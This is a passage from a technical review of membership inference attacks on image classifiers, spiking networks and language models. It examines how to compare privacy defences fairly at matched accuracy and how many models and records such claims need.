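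In a separate test of pre-training, Ding Chen and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The confidence attack's success fell from 82.2% to 58.2%, a bigger difference than between any two architectures in the table. The success of another attack, which predicts a separate threshold for each image, fell only from 81.1% to 72.6%. The confidence attack did worse on the pre-trained ResNet-50 than on Swin-T, but the other attack did better, so these results don't show whether the transformer design itself protects members.

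The other four networks happen to be closely matched in accuracy. VGG-11 and ResNet-50 have the same training and test accuracies to two decimal places, and the confidence attack and LiRA give almost identical results on both. But RMIA reached a balanced accuracy of 77.3% on VGG-11 and 72.8% on ResNet-50. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified 10.4% of members on VGG-11 and 4.3% on ResNet-50. Architectures may therefore differ in vulnerability even at equal accuracy, but the differences depend on the attack and are smaller than they appear in the full table.

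### Are spiking networks inherently more private?

A spiking neural network imitates how biological neurons fire. Each unit accumulates input over several time steps and sends out a spike, an on-or-off signal, when the total crosses a threshold. Moshruba, Alouani and Parsa (2024), in *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?*, compared spiking networks with ordinary ones and concluded that the spiking design itself protects members. They reported training and test accuracy for every pair of networks, and some pairs match much more closely than others. The last column gives the AUC the gap attack would reach on the spiking network, which equals the attack's balanced accuracy.

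| Dataset and network | Ordinary: training / test accuracy | Spiking: training / test accuracy | Attack AUC, ordinary | Attack AUC, spiking | Gap attack AUC, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 99.2% / 73.2% | 99.1% / 73.0% | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 97.5% / 88.7% | 79.8% / 74.9% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 98.3% / 42.5% | 99.4% / 39.9% | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
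| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 98.7% / 70.9% | 88.4% / 60.7% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The VGG16 and ResNet18 pairs provide little evidence about how spiking affects attack success, because the spiking versions had fitted far fewer of their training examples. The small CIFAR-10 networks have almost identical accuracy, but their attack AUCs still differ by 0.23, so accuracy can't explain that difference.

A weak attack can make a model look more private than it is. The small spiking network on CIFAR-100 classified 99.4% of its members correctly but only 39.9% of unseen images. The gap attack, which guesses that an image is a member if the model classifies it correctly, would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.80. The published attack, which used one shadow model and a standard classifier trained on the outputs, reached only 0.58. Its low score isn't evidence of privacy, because it missed most of the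 leakage on this network.

Moshruba and colleagues checked whether overfitting could explain their results. On Fashion-MNIST, the average gap between training and test accuracy was 4.1 points for ordinary networks and 4.7 for spiking ones, and they found similar patterns on a breast cancer dataset and CIFAR-10. However, they left CIFAR-100 out of this check, and similar gaps don't guarantee that models fit their training data similarly well.

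A stronger attack narrowed the difference between spiking and ordinary networks in *On the Privacy Risks of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). Guan, Sharma and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, converted it into a spiking network and trained it further. RMIA's AUC was 0.73 for the spiking network with two time steps, 0.78 with four, and 0.83 for the ordinary network. They then adapted the attack to blank out random parts of each image and average the model's confidence over many such queries, which raised the four-step AUC to 0.81. They report only the unadapted attack's score for the ordinary network, so the remaining difference may be larger than 0.02.

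Guan and colleagues attribute the rise in leakage to the number of time steps. But test accuracy also rose with the number of time steps, from 62.1% to 63.9% to 69.5%. The four-step network was also produced by training the two-step network for 60 more epochs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more time steps from that of longer training.

The training method made a larger difference than either. A four-step spiking network they trained directly had higher test accuracy than the converted one (66.9% against 63.9%) but a much lower AUC (0.60 against 0.78). Their accuracy table omits training accuracy, so the directly trained network may have had a lower AUC simply because it fitted its members less closely.

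*Membership Privacy Evaluation in Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, by Li, Abad and colleagues (2024), reports that converting ordinary networks to spiking ones reduced attack accuracy by up to 11.5%, while test accuracy fell by 7.6%. On recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness over time, spiking networks were up to 10% more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

*Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) revises the 2024 claim, which both researchers had helped make. It concludes that privacy is not an inherent property of spikes and depends on how a network generates and learns from them. Feeding images in as delayed bursts of spikes generally reduced leakage, but on CIFAR-10 it also caused a 15% relative drop in test accuracy. The paper reports that neurons which adapt to their own recent activity reduced leakage without losing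 accuracy, which is a better test because lower accuracy can't explain the result. But the attack still relies on a classifier trained on shadow-model outputs, so it may miss leakage here too.

### What else has to be equal?

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when their accuracy is the same. One reason is training-set size, since each record usually has less influence on a model trained on a larger dataset. In the causal graphs of Baluta and colleagues, larger training sets reduced the success of Shokri and colleagues' attack with both loss functions. A model trained on all of CIFAR-10 will therefore tend to look more private than one trained on half of it, even if the architecture is the same.

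The training data and its labels also affect attack success. When Ding Chen and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, the confidence attack's success on a ResNet-18 rose from 81.9% to 87.4%, although training accuracy stayed at almost 100%. When they used the same images but replaced the 100 classes with broader groups, the attack's success fell to 74.6%. Two developers with identical networks could therefore get different results because one had labelled its data more carefully or chosen an easier task.

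The shadow models must also suit each target equally well. When Guan and colleagues attacked their spiking networks using ordinary networks as shadow models, RMIA's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.68 with two time steps and from 0.78 to 0.74 with four. A drop of this size is about as large as the difference in AUC between their four-step network and the ordinary one. If researchers tune shadow models for a familiar architecture and reuse them on a new one, the new architecture will look more private than it is.

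The way an attacker sets the threshold can also change the comparison. With thresholds chosen from the true labels, RMIA did about equally well on Ding Chen and colleagues' 4-layer network and on the transformer Swin-T, at 63.4% and 62.4%. With thresholds set from shadow models, its accuracy barely dropped on the 4-layer network but fell to 57.2% on Swin-T. This makes Swin-T look clearly more private, although both networks are unchanged.

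## How can models be compared at equal accuracy?

A matched-accuracy comparison measures how well attacks work on two models with the same test accuracy, so that neither looks more private just because it is less accurate. Researchers can pick checkpoints with matching accuracy, plot each method's full trade-off between accuracy and attack success, tune each method to a target accuracy, or adjust for accuracy statistically across many models.

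### Picking checkpoints with equal accuracy

The simplest method needs only saved copies of each model:

1. Train both models and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
2. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on validation records, which are neither members nor among the non-members used in the attack.
3. Take the final accuracy of the less accurate model as the target, and find the first checkpoint of the other model that reaches it.
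4. Train shadow models for each target with the target's own recipe, and stop them at the same epoch.
5. Attack both models, then repeat everything with new random seeds.

The validation records have to be separate from the non-members used in the attack because every accuracy measurement includes some random error. If researchers choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on those non-members, they will favour checkpoints that happen to do well on them, which makes the non-members look slightly more like members.

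In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal used this method to test adversarial regularisation, a defence that trains a classifier alongside a simulated attacker and penalises the classifier when the attacker succeeds. They saved a checkpoint of an undefended model after every epoch and picked the one whose accuracy was close to the defended model's. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of their best threshold attack.

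| Dataset | Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Undefended, fully trained | 99.8% | 80.9% | 67.1% |
| Purchase-100 | Defended | 92.7% | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase-100 | Undefended, stopped early | 92.9% | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| Texas-100 | Undefended, fully trained | 81.0% | 52.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas-100 | Defended | 56.6% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Texas-100 | Undefended, stopped early | 59.3% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

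The defence seems to lower attack success by 8 to 9 points compared with the fully trained models, but by almost nothing compared with the early-stopped models. On Texas-100 the early-stopped model is still 1.5 points more accurate than the defended one, so a slightly earlier checkpoint would have matched its accuracy more closely and probably leaked less. The early-stopped and defended models also have nearly the same training accuracy on Purchase-100, which suggests that the defence does little except slow down fitting. However, these are average-case scores from single models, so the defence might still affect TPR at 0.1% FPR.

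Early stopping is the wrong baseline for defences that leave accuracy unchanged. One such defence, MemGuard, adds noise to a model's output probabilities without changing the predicted class. In the original evaluation, attack accuracy on Texas-100 was 50.3%, but Song and Mittal reached 74.2% with the gap attack, which uses only the predicted class. The original evaluation compared equally accurate models but still underestimated attack success because its attacks were too weak.

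Checkpoints don't always provide a clean match. A run can reach the same accuracy more than once, as the CIFAR-100 model of Ding Chen and colleagues did at epochs 40 and 50, even though its generalisation gap differed by almost 4 points between them. Using the first checkpoint that reaches the target accuracy avoids having to choose. Accuracy can also skip past the target between checkpoints. The same model went from 48.7% to 61.6% between epochs 100 and 110, so checkpoints saved every ten epochs include none that matches a 55% model. And a developer would not deploy a checkpoint from the middle of a long run. A shorter run that lowers its learning rate before the end usually gives a more accurate model than a mid-run checkpoint with the same number of epochs, so it is a stronger baseline.

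### Mirroring and cutout at equal accuracy

In the tables published by Rahmani and colleagues, training with mirrored images appears to cut LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 19.56% to 4.52%, but it also lowers test accuracy from 76.55% to 72.59%. In their early-stopping experiment, the unaugmented model had a TPR of 4.60% when its test accuracy was 72.3%. Mirroring therefore had no benefit over stopping training sooner, which would have given a developer about the same accuracy and leakage.

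Cutout does much better. The model trained with it has a test accuracy of 76.49%, practically the same as the unaugmented model's 76.55%, but the attack's TPR is 9.95%, about half the 19.56% it reaches on the unaugmented model.

All of these figures describe single models, and the mirroring comparison combines two separate experiments. Each experiment includes a fully trained model without augmentation, and the difference between these two models gives some idea of the noise. One has a test accuracy of 76.55% and a TPR of 19.56%, the other 76.8% and 18.28%. Cutout's effect is far larger than that difference. The mirrored model's accuracy is strange, because mirroring usually helps image classifiers. Adding it to cutout raised test accuracy by 5 points, yet using it alone lowered accuracy by 4 points. That run may have gone badly, in which case a second one could give a quite different result.

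Rahmani and colleagues do not report how they trained their shadow models, which adds further doubt. If they attacked the early checkpoint with fully trained shadow models, 4.60% is probably too low and mirroring may help. If they attacked the mirrored model with shadow models trained on unaltered images, 4.52% may be too low and mirroring may do harm. Attackers can also exploit augmentation directly. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) describes attacks that evaluate a set of altered copies of an image together, and it disputes the common finding that augmentation greatly reduces leakage. Kaya and Dumitras (2021) point out in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?* that attacks give only a lower bound on the risk.

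### Matching training accuracy, the gap or the loss instead

Matching the models on something other than test accuracy leads to different conclusions from the same data. The table shows the TPR the unaugmented model would have in each case. Most figures are linearly interpolated between two neighbouring checkpoints, so they are rough.

| What is equal | Unaugmented TPR, compared with mirroring (4.5%) | Unaugmented TPR, compared with cutout (10.0%) |
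|---|---|---|
| Nothing (final models) | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Test accuracy | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Training accuracy | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Generalisation gap | No match | 6.4%, or 18.3% at the nearest late checkpoint |

At equal training accuracy, mirroring again appears to reduce leakage, but the mirrored model's test accuracy is two points lower than the unaugmented model's, which is about 74.6%. Matching on training accuracy leaves this difference out. It is a reasonable method for a scientist who wants to know whether two networks memorise differently once both have fitted their data, but it doesn't tell a developer which one to use.

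Matching models by their gap doesn't give a usable comparison here. The mirrored model's gap of 26.2 points is wider than any the unaugmented model reached. The unaugmented model came close to the cutout model's gap of 22.7 points twice, once while its gap was widening and once near the end of training. Depending on which point is used, the cutout model appears to leak either more than the unaugmented model or about half as much.

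Matching models on the gap can also hide a defence's effect, because many defences work by narrowing the gap. The gap attack's membership advantage equals the gap, so if a defended and an undefended model have the same gap, the defence appears to have no effect on that attack, however well it works. LiRA also uses the model's confidence, so the comparison can still show part of a defence's effect on LiRA, but only the part that doesn't come from narrowing the gap. Statisticians would call the gap a mediator, a variable on the path between cause and outcome, and adjusting for a mediator hides any effect that passes through it.

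Matching models by loss has the same drawback. RelaxLoss is a defence that stops the training loss from falling below a set level. It would look useless next to an undefended model stopped at that training loss, even if the RelaxLoss model had much higher test accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues found that leakage followed the loss gap more smoothly than the accuracy gap, which is a reason to match models by loss gap. But models trained with different loss functions have loss gaps on different scales, so there may be no sensible way to match them on this measure.

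Studying only models with small gaps loses information in a similar way. In *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with seven optimisers and various strengths of regularisation. Test accuracy ranged from 35% to 93%, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points. Attack accuracy stayed close to 50%, reaching at most about 54.5% for the regularised models, and they concluded that neither the optimiser nor the regulariser has a discernible influence on leakage. With gaps that small, the gap attack could never have exceeded 52.4%, so there was little average-case leakage for the optimiser or regulariser to affect. Kim and colleagues, who used LiRA and the strict score, did find a difference between optimisers on CIFAR-10.

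### Convolutional networks against transformers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, asked whether transformers leak more than convolutional networks, the older family of image classifiers that includes the ResNets. They paired networks of similar size, with 24 to 28 million parameters in one pair and 43 to 49 million in the other. All four networks had the same training recipe and reached a training accuracy above 99%. Test accuracy was not matched, but the paper gives it for every network. These are the results for LiRA, with the published spreads:

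| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 0.645 ± 0.028 | 3.2% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T (transformer) | 86.3% | 0.738 ± 0.003 | 3.7% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 87.1% | 0.667 ± 0.011 | 3.3% ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-S (transformer) | 86.4% | 0.739 ± 0.005 | 3.8% ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 0.943 ± 0.001 | 23.8% ± 2.1 |
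| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T (transformer) | 60.0% | 0.976 ± 0.000 | 28.5% ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 56.5% | 0.938 ± 0.002 | 21.3% ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-S (transformer) | 59.0% | 0.964 ± 0.001 | 31.0% ± 1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable. On CIFAR-100 the difference in TPR is large, but the transformers are also 2.5 to 3.7 points more accurate. Matching accuracy would require stopping the transformers' training earlier, which would reduce their leakage by an unknown amount.

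The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence, although the differences look smaller. The transformers are slightly less accurate there, so matching accuracy would mean stopping the ResNets earlier, which would probably widen the difference in leakage. The transformers' AUC is higher by 0.07 to 0.09, well beyond the spreads. Their TPR is only about half a point higher, which could be chance.

An older attack, which trains a neural network on shadow-model outputs, gave less consistent results on CIFAR-10. It was right 69.0% of the time on Swin-T and 63.9% on ResNet-50. On the larger pair of models, whose test accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other, it was right 64.1% of the time on the transformer and 63.2% on the ResNet. That difference is no larger than the noise.

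The same attack scored highest, at 74.7%, on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, so the difference in attack success may not be between convolutional networks and transformers as families. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to such features, including the type of activation function and the way the first layers process the image. The shared training recipe may also contribute, because it follows modern practice for transformers and may not suit all the models equally well.

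### Plotting the whole trade-off

Matching models at one accuracy doesn't show how they compare at other accuracies. A fuller method is to train models with each approach at many settings, save checkpoints, and plot test accuracy against attack success for every model. The models with the best trade-offs form a curve for each approach. Comparing the curves at a given accuracy shows which approach leaks less, and comparing them at a given level of attack success shows which is more accurate.

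Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, compared their defence, HAMP, with early stopping at equal leakage. HAMP trains a model on softened labels and penalises confident answers. When the trained model is queried, HAMP also replaces its output probabilities with those it gives to random inputs, keeping only the original order of the classes. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, undefended models had a test accuracy of 80.9%, and attacks reached a true-positive rate (TPR) of 14.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With HAMP, accuracy was 81.2% and the TPR was 0.4%. An undefended model stopped after 15 epochs had a TPR of 0.67%, but its accuracy was only 68.6%. Across five datasets, HAMP's accuracy was on average 12.5% higher than that of early-stopped models with a similar TPR.

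They also varied HAMP's settings, which allows a comparison at equal accuracy. With a stronger confidence penalty, HAMP had a test accuracy of 68.1% and a TPR of 0.22%, about a third of the early-stopped model's TPR. Comparing only one setting can be misleading. Softening the labels further than the default cut test accuracy from 81.2% to 66.7% but lowered the TPR only from 0.40% to 0.38%. Someone who looked only at that setting would conclude that HAMP gives up 14 points of accuracy for its privacy.

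Curves have two main drawbacks. Each point needs its own shadow models, trained in the same way and stopped at the same epoch. The curve also consists of the best results, so an approach that gets more attempts has more chances of a lucky one. Researchers who try fifty settings of their own defence and three of a rival's will tend to find their own ahead. They can remove this advantage by choosing the settings on one set of runs and measuring leakage on fresh ones.

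Some papers reduce the trade-off between privacy and accuracy to a single score. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) ranks defences by a score that rewards lower attack success and preserved accuracy. Any such score must weight one against the other. If a point of each counted equally, a defence that cut attack success by 20 points and accuracy by 15 would tie with one that cut attack success by 5 points and left accuracy unchanged, though few developers would consider the two equally good.

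Many recent evaluations report accuracy alongside attack success but do not compare models at equal accuracy. In the defence benchmark by Khalil and colleagues, test accuracy is 87.5% for the undefended model, 89.6% with early stopping and 61.2% with differential privacy. *Leaky Students* (2026), which attacks language models trained to imitate a larger model, reports that updating only a small set of added parameters reduced both leakage and task improvement compared with updating the whole model. Stopping full training at the same level of improvement would show whether the smaller update still leaks less.

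### Tuning each method to a target accuracy

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) set a minimum accuracy and tuned each defence for privacy while keeping its accuracy above that level. One of the three faults they found in earlier evaluations was a weak baseline. Designers of new defences usually compare them with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every update. With enough noise, DP-SGD guarantees differential privacy, but accuracy falls sharply. None of the five original evaluations they examined included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new defences were bound to look more useful than DP-SGD.

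The new defences come with no guarantee, so Aerni and colleagues argued that DP-SGD should not have to provide one either. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Require a test accuracy of at least 88% on CIFAR-10.
2. For each defence with adjustable privacy settings, search for the strongest setting that still meets the requirement.
3. Do the same for DP-SGD, using recent improvements to the method and very little noise.
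4. Train 64 models per defence on almost the whole dataset. Put each of 500 test cases into a random half of the models.
5. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.

They ran the attacks twice, once on 500 ordinary images and once on 500 canaries, which are records, such as mislabelled images, chosen to be as exposed as the most vulnerable ones in real data. They also adapted the attack to the defence. For instance, because HAMP disguises the model's probabilities, they used only whether the model classified 18 altered copies of each image correctly.

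| Method | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
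| Distillation on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA (distillation from several models) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Undefended | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD clearly protects privacy best. The attack's TPR on canaries is more than ten times as high against HAMP, the best of the other defences, as against DP-SGD. This DP-SGD model has an $\varepsilon$ above 3,000, so its formal guarantee is worthless, but in practice it leaks far less than the alternatives.

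The result for models above 91% accuracy is less clear. Aerni and colleagues stress that competing methods of similar accuracy leak at least 5.5 times as much on canaries as their DP-SGD baseline, which is 91.1% accurate. But the two distillation methods, which they ran with settings from earlier work, are more accurate than that baseline. At a matched accuracy of 91.8%, DP-SGD's advantage on canaries is smaller, at 63.2% against 72.2%, and distillation on synthetic images leaks less on ordinary images, at 1.3% against 4.8%.

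These rows also show that accuracies must match closely. Raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased its TPR on canaries almost sevenfold, so a comparison that treated the two settings as equally accurate could reach very different conclusions depending on which one it used. Setting a minimum accuracy is therefore not enough, and all methods should end up at nearly the same accuracy.

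Models matched at 88% accuracy still differ in other ways. HAMP and RelaxLoss followed their original recipes, which use no data augmentation, whereas the DP-SGD models used plenty of it. Augmentation often raises accuracy, which would have allowed stronger privacy settings at 88%, so it may explain part of DP-SGD's lead. The canary figures for the two self-supervised methods are for an attacker who can inspect part of the network, while the others are for one who sees only outputs. The comparison also includes no undefended model whose training was stopped at 88%, so it doesn't show which of these defences would beat early stopping.

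The HAMP results also qualify the earlier comparison by Chen and Pattabiraman. They trained shadow models with the full defence, and their nine attacks included some that use only predicted classes. But they measured leakage over ordinary records, where HAMP looks good in both studies. In the later study, its protection failed mainly on the canaries.

Tuning models to a target accuracy works well when a method has a setting that trades accuracy for privacy. However, a carefully tuned baseline will beat a carelessly tuned rival, so it helps to give each method the same number of tuning attempts. Sometimes a standard training recipe reduces leakage without lowering accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez's regularised CIFAR-10 models were slightly more accurate than the baseline and leaked about a quarter as much.

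### Stratification and regression

Researchers who have many models from each method can match accuracy after training by stratification, which means sorting the models into narrow bands of test accuracy and comparing methods only within a band. The comparisons above use two such bands from the sixteen models that Rahmani and colleagues list. The 72–73% band contains the mirrored model and one unaugmented checkpoint, and the 76–77% band contains the cutout model and two unaugmented models.

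Many accuracy bands contain only one method. The models trained with cropping have test accuracies of 82% or more, while the unaugmented network never exceeded 76.8%, so no unaugmented model matches them in accuracy. Cropping can still be judged better without matching, because cropping alone gave both higher accuracy (84.3%) and a far lower TPR (0.73%). To measure the benefit at equal accuracy, one would stop training the cropped model at about 76.5% test accuracy and attack it there.

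Regression uses all the models at once. A simple version fits

$$\log_{10}\text{TPR} = a + b\,m + c\,a_{\text{test}},$$

where $m$ is 1 for the new method and 0 for the old one. The estimated ratio of TPRs at equal test accuracy is then $10^b$. If $b$ is −0.3, the new method halves the TPR.

The choice of variables matters as much here as in direct matching. Adding training accuracy to the equation makes the coefficient $b$ leave out everything the method achieves by narrowing the gap, because two models with equal training accuracy and equal test accuracy also have equal gaps. Regression also produces an estimate when the two methods have no accuracies in common, by extending a straight line into a region without data. A plot of the models shows this lack of overlap, which the equation alone does not reveal.

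Checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Ten checkpoints from each of two runs give twenty data points but only two random starts. Treating them as twenty separate models makes the result look far more certain than it is, so the analysis should use the number of runs as its sample size.

### How many models and records does a claim need?

Suppose a model classifies 75% of 10,000 test records correctly. The standard error of that figure is

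$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{10{,}000}} = 0.43 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If each of two models has its own test set, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 0.61 percentage points, so two models that appear equally accurate could easily differ by a point. Using the same test records for both reduces the standard error, because the models misclassify many of the same records. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the records, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.39 points.

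Errors of this size matter because leakage can change quickly with accuracy. Between Rahmani and colleagues' third and fourth checkpoints, test accuracy rose by 0.9 points and TPR rose by a factor of 1.8. At that rate, a mismatch of 0.6 points changes TPR by a factor of about 1.5, enough to create or hide a moderate effect. Their models were probably each tested on 30,000 records, which lowers the standard error of each accuracy measurement to about 0.26 points. Even so, the 0.29-point difference between the mirrored model and its early-stopped partner is well within sampling error.

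The strict score is also subject to sampling error. With 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means only 10 false positives, so the true FPR at that threshold could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Under the bell-curve model with members and non-members two standard deviations apart, the TPR at those rates would range from about 10% to 18%. Reducing the relative uncertainty in the FPR to about 10% takes 100 false positives, which requires 100,000 guesses about non-members at an FPR of 0.1%.

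No single CIFAR model has that many non-members, so the guesses must come from several models. Aerni and colleagues say the number of models times the number of test cases must be much larger than 1/FPR. They use 64 models and 500 test cases, which gives 32,000 guesses. Half of these concern non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. That is enough to distinguish a TPR of 3% from one of 30%, but not to rank defences whose TPRs differ by a few percentage points. Repeated guesses about the same images also provide less information than guesses about new ones.

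The number of seeds depends on how much leakage varies between training runs. If the TPR has a standard deviation of $s$ and the claimed difference is $\delta$, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the baseline CIFAR-10 models of Jebreel and Sánchez, the TPR averaged 10.3% with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Detecting a drop of one point there takes about 5 models per method, and a drop of half a point takes about 20. Their pre-trained models leaked much less, and the standard deviation was about a quarter of the average. In that range, showing that a method halves leakage takes about 4 models each, and showing that it removes a quarter takes about 16.

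These are minimum figures. The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers, and the measured spread leaves out variation from the choice of shadow models, because nearly the same ones were used for every target. A reasonable standard for a claim such as "this defence halves leakage at equal accuracy" is at least five independently trained models per method and about 100,000 guesses about non-members, with accuracies matched to within a few tenths of a point. Smaller effects need more models, more guesses and closer matching. Claims about which individual records are exposed need repeated runs of the whole attack, since Jebreel and Sánchez found that the list of flagged records changes considerably from run to run.

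Researchers can match shadow models to the target at every checkpoint without training a new set for each one. If they train 64 models per method and save all of them after every epoch, they can later choose epochs at which the methods have equal accuracy and attack each model using the other 63 from the same epoch as shadow models. This mostly takes extra disk space and time to query the saved models.

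## Does the pattern hold for language models?

The pattern holds only partly for language models. Attacks do get stronger when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. But developers usually train a language model on most of its text only about once, so it can become very capable while each document has had little chance to affect it detectably.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a document is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers track held-out loss, the loss on text outside the training data, in place of test accuracy.

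In a single pass over the data, every batch is new to the model, so even the training loss is measured on text the model has never seen. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to how often the model has seen any one text. Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, processes 1,024 text sequences per update. After 97,000 updates, a Pythia model has seen about 99 million sequences, nearly all of them once. After the same number of updates, an image classifier trained on 25,000 images in batches of 128 would have seen each image about 500 times.

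### Weak attacks on pretrained models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Across the whole training collection, the loss-threshold attack's AUC rose from 0.502 on the smallest model to 0.513 on the largest. The best attack took the text's loss under the Pythia model and subtracted its loss under a reference model, a separate language model used to judge how difficult the text is. Its AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.558. Larger models leaked slightly more, but a 75-fold increase in size added less than 0.05 to either attack's AUC. The attacks worked better on computer code, with AUCs of up to 0.72.

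Duan and colleagues also attacked checkpoints saved during a single pass over the training data. At each checkpoint, they drew members only from the last 100 updates, so that forgetting of older members would not distort the comparison. Attack success began near chance, rose quickly over the next few thousand updates, then declined slowly. They suggest that the model overfits while it has seen little data and generalises better as it sees more. If so, further training improved these models while making the attacks less successful, the opposite of what usually happens in image classifiers.

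Repeating the data, by contrast, made attacks more successful. In one set of 2.8-billion-parameter models, every model trained on 55 billion tokens in total, but some trained on fresh text throughout and others on a smaller collection repeated up to 14 times. Attack success rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Since the amount of training was the same, the repetition must have caused the increase.

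### Attacks that detected dates instead of membership

Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7 on pretrained models. Many of these results came from comparing members and non-members that differed in ways unrelated to training. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written since the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack can separate them by spotting recent names and topics. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das, Zhang and Tramèr exposed the problem by using a classifier that only counted words and never queried the language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR), far more than the best published attack on that benchmark.

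Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect. The reference-model attack on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia articles when members and non-members came from the same period. When they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC for the same model rose to 0.796. The newer articles shared far fewer seven-word phrases with the training data, which made them harder for the model to predict.

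Selecting non-members that are unlike the training data has the same effect even without a difference in dates. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word phrases with the training data, one attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. With this stricter selection, the test measures whether a text resembles the training data rather than whether the model trained on it, so the rise doesn't mean that the first figure was too low.

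Removing duplicates can also create a false signal. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a collection. If both copies land in the training set, removing duplicates deletes one. If both land in the validation set, and researchers check that set only against the training set, both remain. The non-members then contain more of these rare documents than the members. Wang and colleagues cite a word-counting classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some sets prepared this way, again without using the language model.

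To avoid such differences, Wang and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint from near the end of the first pass through the training data and treated sequences seen before it as members and those after it as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance, and word-based classifiers could not tell them apart. Six published attacks also failed on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their AUCs lay between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

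This is good evidence that simple attacks fail on these models, but not that the models leak nothing. With a standard error of about 0.013, the test could easily have missed an AUC of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also left out the usually stronger attacks that need a reference model or shadow models.

### Strong attacks at scale

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models, which required training more than 4,000 of them. They used 128 shadow models for each attack and trained each one on a random half of a collection of web texts, so the texts used in training did not differ systematically in date or source from those left out.

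In the first experiment, larger models got proportionally more training data, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This follows the Chinchilla rule, a common recipe for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. Each model made one pass over its data.

| Parameters | Training texts | LiRA, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
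| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The larger models reached lower held-out loss, but they did not consistently leak more or less. The rank correlation between size and AUC is −0.26, which is no evidence of a trend with only eight models. Hayes and colleagues had expected leakage to stay level and can't fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters. One possible cause is the peak learning rate, which appears to have been the same for all the models and may not have suited every size.

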